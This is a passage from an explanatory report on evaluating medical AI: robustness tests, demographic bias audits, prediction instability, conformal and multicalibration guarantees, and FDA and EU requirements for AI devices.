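Checking that each version implies the other matters because "chest pain for three days" implies "chest pain", but not the reverse, and the duration might affect the diagnosis. The study's main weakness is that only one doctor took part, so it can't measure how often doctors would disagree about whether two versions mean the same thing.

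### Realistic changes and worst-case changes

A hospital would expect to encounter rewordings, darker images and different scanner settings. If a tester samples these changes in the proportions that occur there, the results estimate how often the model will fail in practice, but they can't rule out failures from other harmless changes.

Another approach is to set a mathematical limit on how much the input can change, then have an algorithm search for the most harmful combination of changes within that limit. For an image, the limit might be that no pixel can change by more than two steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which most people wouldn't notice.

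A worst-case change can affect a model's score far more than random noise within the same limit. Consider a simple model that scores a 224 × 224 image by adding up its pixel values, with weights that are equal in size but positive for some pixels and negative for others. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, whereas changes that move every pixel by the full amount in the harmful direction all add up. With n pixels, the worst case shifts the score √(3n) times as much as typical random noise, or about 390 times for this image. A model can therefore handle ordinary noise for years and still fail when an image is changed in a way nobody can see.

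Worst-case changes matter most when someone might alter an input deliberately, or when a developer wants to guarantee that no change within a set limit will alter the result. A search that finds no such change doesn't provide that guarantee, because a better search might find one.

A numerical limit can also exclude harmless changes and allow harmful ones. Rotating an X-ray by two degrees can change many pixels by far more than two steps without affecting the diagnosis. For text, Alkaeed and colleagues describe a method by Jin and colleagues that swaps synonyms while keeping a similarity score above 0.84. The method sharply reduced a language model's accuracy, but human checkers found that 3% of the altered texts had changed meaning.

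### A model can be stable because it ignores the image

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tests whether models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays change their answers when the question is reworded. The image stays the same, but "Is there a pneumothorax?" might become "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" The benchmark has 26,850 questions and 92,856 rewordings. On MIMIC-CXR images, the rate of changed answers ranged from 3.3% for a specially tuned version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, to 36.8% for RadFM. GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8%, but these two were tested on the 500 hardest questions, so their rates aren't comparable with the others.

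The researchers then replaced the X-rays with blank images or with another patient's X-ray. These are the results for questions about whether a finding is present:

| Result | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after rewording | 18.2% | 9.4% |
| Same answer with a blank image | 66.4% | 85.0% |
| Changed answer with another patient's image | 30.8% | 19.6% |

The larger model was more stable under rewording, but it also gave the same answer 85% of the time when a blank image replaced the X-ray. Some of its stability probably came from guessing the likely answer from the question. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many answers should stay the same even when the image changes. If a finding is absent in 80% of patients, "no" is the right answer for the original X-ray in most blank-image comparisons, and two random patients will have different right answers only 32%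 of the time.

The ranking is also uncertain, because the larger model changed its answer more often than the smaller one across all the MIMIC-CXR questions (10.6% against 6.7%). The paper doesn't explain the reversal.

The pathology study gives clearer evidence that stability can be misleading. SlideChat was the most stable of the four systems tested, yet its accuracy did not measurably fall when the researchers removed the slide or substituted the wrong one. A stability test therefore needs a companion test with changes that *should* alter the answer, such as X-rays from the same patient before and after a lung collapses. The second test will expose a model that passes the first by always answering "no".

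### Changing only a patient's sex, race or income

Testers can use the same method to look for bias by changing a patient's stated sex, race or income and leaving the clinical facts alone. This measures a group difference within each case, so differences in age, hospital or severity can't explain the result. But it doesn't measure how well the model works for real patients in each group.

A model's answers can change because of general instability as well as bias, so the number of changed answers doesn't measure bias alone. Suppose changing "White" to "Black" in 1,000 emergency cases makes the model treat 60 as more urgent and 40 as less urgent. The model changes 10% of its answers, but the net difference between the groups is only two percentage points. Most of the changes may be instability, which harms patients without consistently favouring one group.

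Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 MedQA questions, with and without an opening phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The six phrases covered two sexes and three racial or ethnic groups. In 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%), the model's answers with and without the phrase differed.

That figure is weak evidence about the effect of race or sex. The models ran with a setting that makes answers partly random, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from the effect of adding any phrase. Some of the phrases also contradicted the case. One version described a 45-year-old white male who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". The paper's rates for individual models, from 16.0% to 59.3%, average 36% rather than 20.3%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Comparing the "Black male" version directly with the "White male"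 version, over repeated runs, would have been more informative.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, has a better design. It changes a patient's sex, either alone or together with the name, and separately swaps one name for another typical of the same sex and race. The second swap is a useful control because it shows how often the model changes its answer when the patient's group stays the same. The audit also leaves out pregnancy and complaints specific to one sex. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) applies the same principle to social circumstances, adding one phrase at a time to say, for example, that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance.

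The largest of these studies, by Omar and colleagues, tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details, and the models produced more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ groups were recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as other patients. High-income patients were recommended advanced imaging more often. These differences appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple tests, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

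The direction of bias can depend on the decision. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often but assessed women as needing less pain medication.

An answer can change with a patient's demographics and still be correct. A 25-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man with the same pain does not. A patient without insurance may need a cheaper drug, though the diagnosis should stay the same. For predictions, a demographic label may provide real information about risk. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, cites a study in which GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, predicted death rates of 56.5% for White patients and 62.3% for Black patients. Whether that gap is an error depends on the patients'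 actual death rates.

Doctors should therefore write down the acceptable answers for each version of a case before the test. The differences Omar and colleagues found are worrying partly because neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported them. Where doctors disagree about whether an attribute is relevant, the tester should report those cases separately instead of counting every change as bias.

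### Would a retrained model give the same answer?

A patient's result can also depend on accidents in how developers built the model, such as which patients were in the training data. Riley and Collins propose a way to measure this in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (2023). A developer resamples the original patients, as in the earlier test for chance gaps, to get a new training set of the same size, then repeats every step of building the model. After doing this at least 200 times, the developer compares each patient's predictions across the resulting models.

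They tested the method on models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack:

| Patients in training data | Average difference from the original prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.0 points | A patient with a predicted risk of 50% could get anything from 10% to 80% |
| 752 | 1.9 points | A patient with a predicted risk of 40% could get 20% to 60% |
| 40,830 | 0.3 points | |

The average differences are small because most patients had a low risk. With 752 patients, the minimum under the researchers' own formula, AUROC ranged only from about 0.74 to 0.79 across the retrained models, so it would be a poor guide to how much some individual predictions varied. Predictions were also less stable for women than for men (2.7 points versus 1.7), possibly because women's predicted risks were higher.

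Neural networks can vary even with identical training data, because training starts from random settings and processes the data in a random order. A random seed is the number that determines these choices. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the two effects by training each type of model 100 times on simulated data. The table shows how widely predictions varied for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, leaving out the most extreme 5% of predictions:

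| Model trained on 500 patients | New training data each time | Same data, new random seed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26 points | 0 points |
| Large neural network | 49 points | 14 points |

Both models were about 73% accurate. In this test, new data had more than three times the effect of new seeds, although the paper describes the two effects as comparable. Training the neural network on 5,000 patients reduced its spread with new data from 49 points to 15.

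A wide spread matters most when it crosses a decision threshold. Miller and Blume measure this as the share of pairs of retrained models that reach different decisions about a patient. If 80 of 100 models recommend treatment and 20 don't, 32% of pairs disagree. In their heart-attack data, the neural network's predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but these patients were usually far enough above the 7% threshold that the decision stayed the same.

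Choosing a different modelling method can change decisions too. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built three models with an AUROC of 0.84 to detect blood clots in the leg. For one patient, one model predicted a risk of 2.8%, above the 2% threshold, while the other two predicted about 1.2%. At that threshold, one model flagged every patient, while another cleared 75% of patients without a clot.

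In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained sets of 50 networks on medical images. The networks in each set differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. The share of images on which at least one network disagreed ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound. Because one differing network out of 50 is enough to count an image, two networks chosen at random would disagree much less often.

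The claim that these networks were equally good is also weaker for breast ultrasound, which had only 156 test images. The researchers' test could detect a difference in accuracy between two networks only if it exceeded ten percentage points, so some of the disagreement may come from networks that were worse.

The number of models affects group comparisons in the same way. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* found a gap between two models in 5.7% of patient groups. With five models, which form ten pairs, at least one pair had a gap in 42.4% of groups. Ten independent comparisons, each with a 5.7% chance of a gap, would produce at least one gap in 44% of groups.

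Disagreement between retrained models identifies patients whose result depends on chance and might change after a routine update. It doesn't show which model is right, and some disagreement is unavoidable for patients close to a threshold. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several networks and referring a patient to a doctor unless they all agree. This made the remaining predictions more accurate in most of their tests, but it means more work for doctors. It also can't catch cases that every network gets wrong, which occurred in their chest X-ray data even with ten networks.

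## Can a minimum be guaranteed for every group or patient, and do the rules require one?

A test can put an upper limit on how often a model misses a disease, but it can't prove that the model never does. If a model detects the disease in all n patients who have it, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A model with a miss rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of detecting all n cases, and setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. The limit is about 10% after 30 patients without a miss, and 1% after 300.

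To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of cases in every group, a tester therefore needs about 300 patients with the disease in each one. With eight groups and a base rate of 5%, that means testing about 48,000 people. Even a good model can fail such a strict test by bad luck. Allowing a few misses makes this less likely but requires more patients:

| Misses allowed | Patients with the disease needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
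|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The tester must choose the number of allowed misses in advance. If the tester allows none, a model that misses one patient in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing in one group but a 9% chance of passing in all eight.

The limit applies to a group's average, so it doesn't protect each patient. A model could miss every patient with a rare form of the disease and still have a miss rate below 1%. To set the same limit for one person, a tester would need about 300 independent results from that person. This might be possible for a device that monitors someone every day, but not for a cancer diagnosis.

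### Conformal prediction

Another way to guarantee a minimum is to let the model give a less precise answer. Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses or a range of values, that is large enough to include the correct one at a chosen rate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

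1. Train a model on some of the patients.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes of the other patients, and record the size of each error.
3. Rank the errors. With 99 patients and a target of 95%, find the 95th smallest, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

If the 95th smallest error is 4 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg, the doctor tells the patient to expect a fall of 8 to 16 mmHg. The new patient's error is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This is true even for a bad model, although its ranges will be wide. But the new patient must come from the same population as the other 99, so the guarantee may not hold at another hospital.

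The 95% is also an average over all patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else. For example, if 4% of patients are under 25 and the ranges are wrong for all of them but right for 99% of older patients, they are still right for 95% overall.

A developer can prevent this in named groups by repeating steps 2 to 4 within each one. Each group needs at least 19 patients for a 95% guarantee, because with fewer the method gives an infinitely wide range. Some patients belong to more than one group, as a woman over 80 does if the groups include women and people over 80. Giving these patients the widest of their groups' ranges keeps the guarantee in all of those groups.

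The same reasoning can guarantee a minimum sensitivity. If a developer has scores for 99 patients in one group who have the disease and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, a new patient from that group who has the disease has a 95% chance of scoring at or above it. The 95% is an average over all the samples of 99 patients the developer might have drawn. With any one sample, the true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.98.

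Lowering the threshold to guarantee a minimum sensitivity causes more false alarms. In group A of the earlier bell-curve example, a sensitivity of 95% requires a threshold so low that the model also flags 56% of healthy patients. Guaranteeing the same minimum to every group therefore doesn't mean that the model serves them equally well, because groups for which it works badly get wider ranges or more false alarms.

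### Why the guarantee can't cover every individual

Ideally, a range would have a 95% chance of containing the true value for each patient, given that person's age, history and symptoms. Barber and colleagues explain that earlier researchers proved no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If patients' characteristics vary continuously, as blood test results do, a method with this guarantee would give almost every patient a range of infinite average width.

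A new patient will almost never have exactly the same characteristics as anyone in the data. Unless the developer assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, the new patient's outcome could be completely different from everyone else's.

Barber and colleagues therefore considered the weaker goal of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, whether or not anyone has named the group. A developer can achieve this by aiming for 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of patients then get a wrong range. Even if they all belonged to one group that makes up 10% of patients, only 5% of that group would get a wrong range.

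If the errors follow a bell curve, raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% makes the ranges 43% wider and raises the minimum number of patients in step 2 from 19 to 199. Protecting groups as small as 1% of patients requires 99.95% coverage, which makes the ranges 78% wider than at 95% and takes at least 1,999 patients. Barber and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better than this simple solution.

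They suggest the more practical goal of guaranteeing coverage only for certain kinds of group, such as patients who resemble one another. A patient wants to know that the predictions work for similar people, and has little reason to care whether they work for an arbitrary collection of dissimilar ones. Such guarantees are possible, but they become harder to provide as the collection of groups becomes more complex.

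Another option is to make an assumption about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès that gives an approximate guarantee for individuals, but the guarantee depends on the errors following a mixture of distributions.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a similar compromise for predicted risks. A model is multicalibrated if it is well calibrated at every level of risk in every group on a list, including overlapping groups such as women, people over 80 and women over 80.

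A developer can adjust an existing model to meet this standard:

1. Divide each group's patients by predicted risk.
2. Look for a group and risk level where the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than a chosen tolerance.
3. Raise or lower those patients' predictions by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such differences remain, then check the result on new patients.

Each correction reduces the average squared error on the data used, so the process eventually stops. In the earlier example of 50 men and 50 women, multicalibration by sex would raise the women's predictions, which were too low, and lower the men's, which were too high.

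A longer list of groups brings the guarantee closer to individual patients but requires more data. With 32 groups and ten levels of risk, the developer has to estimate 320 frequencies, many of them from very few patients.

Multicalibration doesn't guarantee that a model can detect disease in each group. If 5% of women and 20% of men have a disease, a model that predicts a 5% risk for every woman and 20% for every man is perfectly calibrated for both sexes. But it can't distinguish a woman who has the disease from one who doesn't.

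### Turning a list of scenarios into tests

These guarantees all concern performance on patients like those in the data, so they don't establish how a model will handle a misspelled request or a damaged image. Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a robustness specification, a list of the situations that matter most for a model's task. For each situation, the developer identifies what could go wrong and which measure of performance must not degrade, then designs a few tests.

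Their first example is a chatbot that helps patients request over-the-counter medicines. Its nine scenarios include conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, dosage limits, drug interactions, typing errors and requests for prescription drugs, which the chatbot should refuse. Their second is an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans. Its ten scenarios include scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common image artefacts, comparisons of up to five images and images that aren't MRI scans.

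Both lists describe the software as "extensively tested", but neither gives a number of test cases or a pass mark. A developer would still have several decisions to make:

| Scenario | Possible test | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Patient asks for a prescription drug | Make 300 different requests and count how many the chatbot accepts | Whether one failure is too many |
| Request contains typing errors | Add errors to requests with known answers | How many answers may change |
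| Scans come from four manufacturers | Compare the accuracy of reports for each manufacturer | The lowest acceptable accuracy and the largest acceptable gap |
| Scan has artefacts | Add artefacts to clear scans | How many scans the assistant may refuse |

The number of refusals matters because the MRI assistant may decline to report on poor images. If patients in one group find it harder to lie still, the assistant might refuse more of their scans. A tester who counted only completed reports would miss this.

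Showing a failure rate below 1% in each of the ten MRI scenarios would take about 3,000 cases, 300 for each, without a single failure. Testing each manufacturer's scans separately would add another 900. The cases must also be independent, so 300 rewordings of one request wouldn't count as 300 requests.

Neither list includes patients' age, sex or race. In their supplement, Xian and colleagues recommend that tests of diagnostic models measure the disparity between groups defined by such traits, or the accuracy in the worst-performing group, so a developer should add the relevant groups to the specification. They acknowledge that some uses require a minimum for every case but don't propose one. They want researchers to agree on specifications that regulators could use to set numerical limits.

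### What US rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including AI software. Its general advice on AI devices is not binding, but it has binding rules for particular types of device.

One of these rules includes a numerical minimum. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), an FDA order that took effect on 24 April 2026, sets requirements for software that helps doctors trained in skin cancer assess suspicious lesions. The software must have a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions with high metastatic potential (cancers likely to spread, such as melanoma). A manufacturer can submit a lower figure with a clinical justification. The manufacturer must also show that doctors are more accurate with the software than without it.

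Manufacturers must test the software on people who represent the intended patients in age, skin type and the part of the body affected, and analyse the results by these factors. The labelling must give results for all clinically relevant groups and identify any group for which the software has not been validated or may not work as expected. The FDA strengthened the requirements after an advisory panel met in 2022. Most of the panel thought there was too little information to set adequate requirements for these devices, but the FDA disagreed.

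The 90% minimum applies to all high-risk lesions together, so a device can meet it while performing badly on one skin type. If the software catches 350 of 380 melanomas in patients with lighter skin and 12 of 20 in patients with darker skin, its sensitivity is 90.5% overall but 60% for darker skin. The manufacturer would have to report the lower figure, and the FDA could object to it, but the order sets no minimum for each skin type.

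The order also does not specify whether the 90% minimum applies to the measured sensitivity or to the lower end of its confidence interval. One commenter recommended the second, stricter standard, but the FDA did not include it in the order. If a device caught 45 of 50 melanomas, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 79% to 96%.

Manufacturers must also collect data after the device goes on sale, unless the FDA decides that the earlier tests are sufficient. One purpose is to learn more about groups in which skin cancer is rare. The FDA generally expects manufacturers to finish enrolling patients for these studies within three years of agreeing the study plan.

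Another binding rule, *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, from June 2026, covers software that takes measurements from medical images and that manufacturers can update under a plan set out in advance. The test set must contain enough patients from important groups to estimate performance in each with a confidence interval, but the rule doesn't specify how narrow the interval must be. Labelling must include a summary of results broken down by relevant confounders, and a warning if the software may work less well for certain groups.

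The FDA's draft guidance for AI devices in general, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends analysing results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment. It also suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate for clinical testing. If a device performs badly in one group, the FDA may consider it unsafe for that group and limit its intended use.

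However, under the draft, a manufacturer needs adequate statistical power for a group only if it makes a specific claim about performance in that group. Otherwise, it should include "reasonable numbers of patients" so that the results are meaningful. This is practical for rare groups, but a device could reach the market after tests too small to detect a serious gap in performance.

The advice was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it was one of the FDA's priorities for the coming year. The agency is at an earlier stage with generative AI devices. In August 2026, it issued a discussion paper asking how to assess them before and after they go on sale (FDA, 2026).

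### European rules and reporting guidelines

The EU AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk. It requires their developers to use data that sufficiently represent the people the system is for and, where appropriate, to describe its performance for specific groups in the instructions. The Act also requires such systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults (quoted by Xian and colleagues), but that wording is too vague to serve as a pass mark.

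These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, the EU published a regulation amending the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment moved the deadline for AI safety components in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The eventual requirements may also change. According to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements where laws on particular products already contain similar ones for AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This may make it easier to test for performance gaps between groups.

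The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence that a device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, recommends that researchers report performance with confidence intervals for key groups and describe any steps they took to make the model fairer.

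None of these documents sets a maximum gap between patient groups or a minimum for individual patients:

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Numerical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| FDA order on skin-lesion software | Binding | 90% sensitivity for high-risk lesions, or a justification for less |
| FDA rule on image-measurement software | Binding | None |
| FDA draft advice on AI devices | Recommendation | None |
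| EU AI Act | Binding on medical devices from August 2028 | None |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | None |
| TRIPOD+AI | Recommendation | None |

One reason to avoid a universal limit on the performance gap between groups is that manufacturers could meet it by making a device worse for the groups it serves best. A minimum for each group doesn't have this problem, but the right figure depends on the disease and on how much harm a missed case does. A regulator could set minimums for one type of device at a time, as the FDA did for high-risk skin lesions, and apply them to each patient group with enough cases to test.

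### How often manufacturers publish results by group

Public documents often contain too little information for a hospital to compare groups. RAPS (2025), an association of regulatory professionals, describes an audit by Siontis and colleagues of about 900 AI devices authorised by the FDA. Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 55.9% of the devices. Of those roughly 500 studies, 145 (28.7%) provided information on sex subgroups and 117 (23.2%) on age subgroups, or about 16% and 13% of all the devices.

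The share that published separate results for men and women may be even lower, because information on subgroups could mean only the number of patients in each. But manufacturers may also have given the FDA results that don't appear in public documents. The audit is therefore a better measure of what a hospital can find out than of what manufacturers tested. It also predates the FDA's 2026 rules.

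In a larger audit published in August 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for clinical trials of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 (HealthDay, 2026). AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, meaning one that follows patients forward in time. Three had been tested for effects on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The researchers also criticised many of the studies for using small groups of similar patients and for limited subgroup analyses.

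A device with no registered trial may still have been tested, because a manufacturer can measure sensitivity on stored images. But such a test can't show whether doctors' use of the device benefits patients in one group more than those in another.

An audit of 24 devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias found similar gaps. Most of these devices measure the volume of brain structures, HMP Global Learning Network reports. According to AuntMinnie's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology*, the public documents rarely gave patients' race or ethnicity. FDA summaries included data from outside testing for only two devices, while journal articles did so for ten. A hospital that relied only on the FDA summaries would therefore miss most of the published evidence from outside testing.
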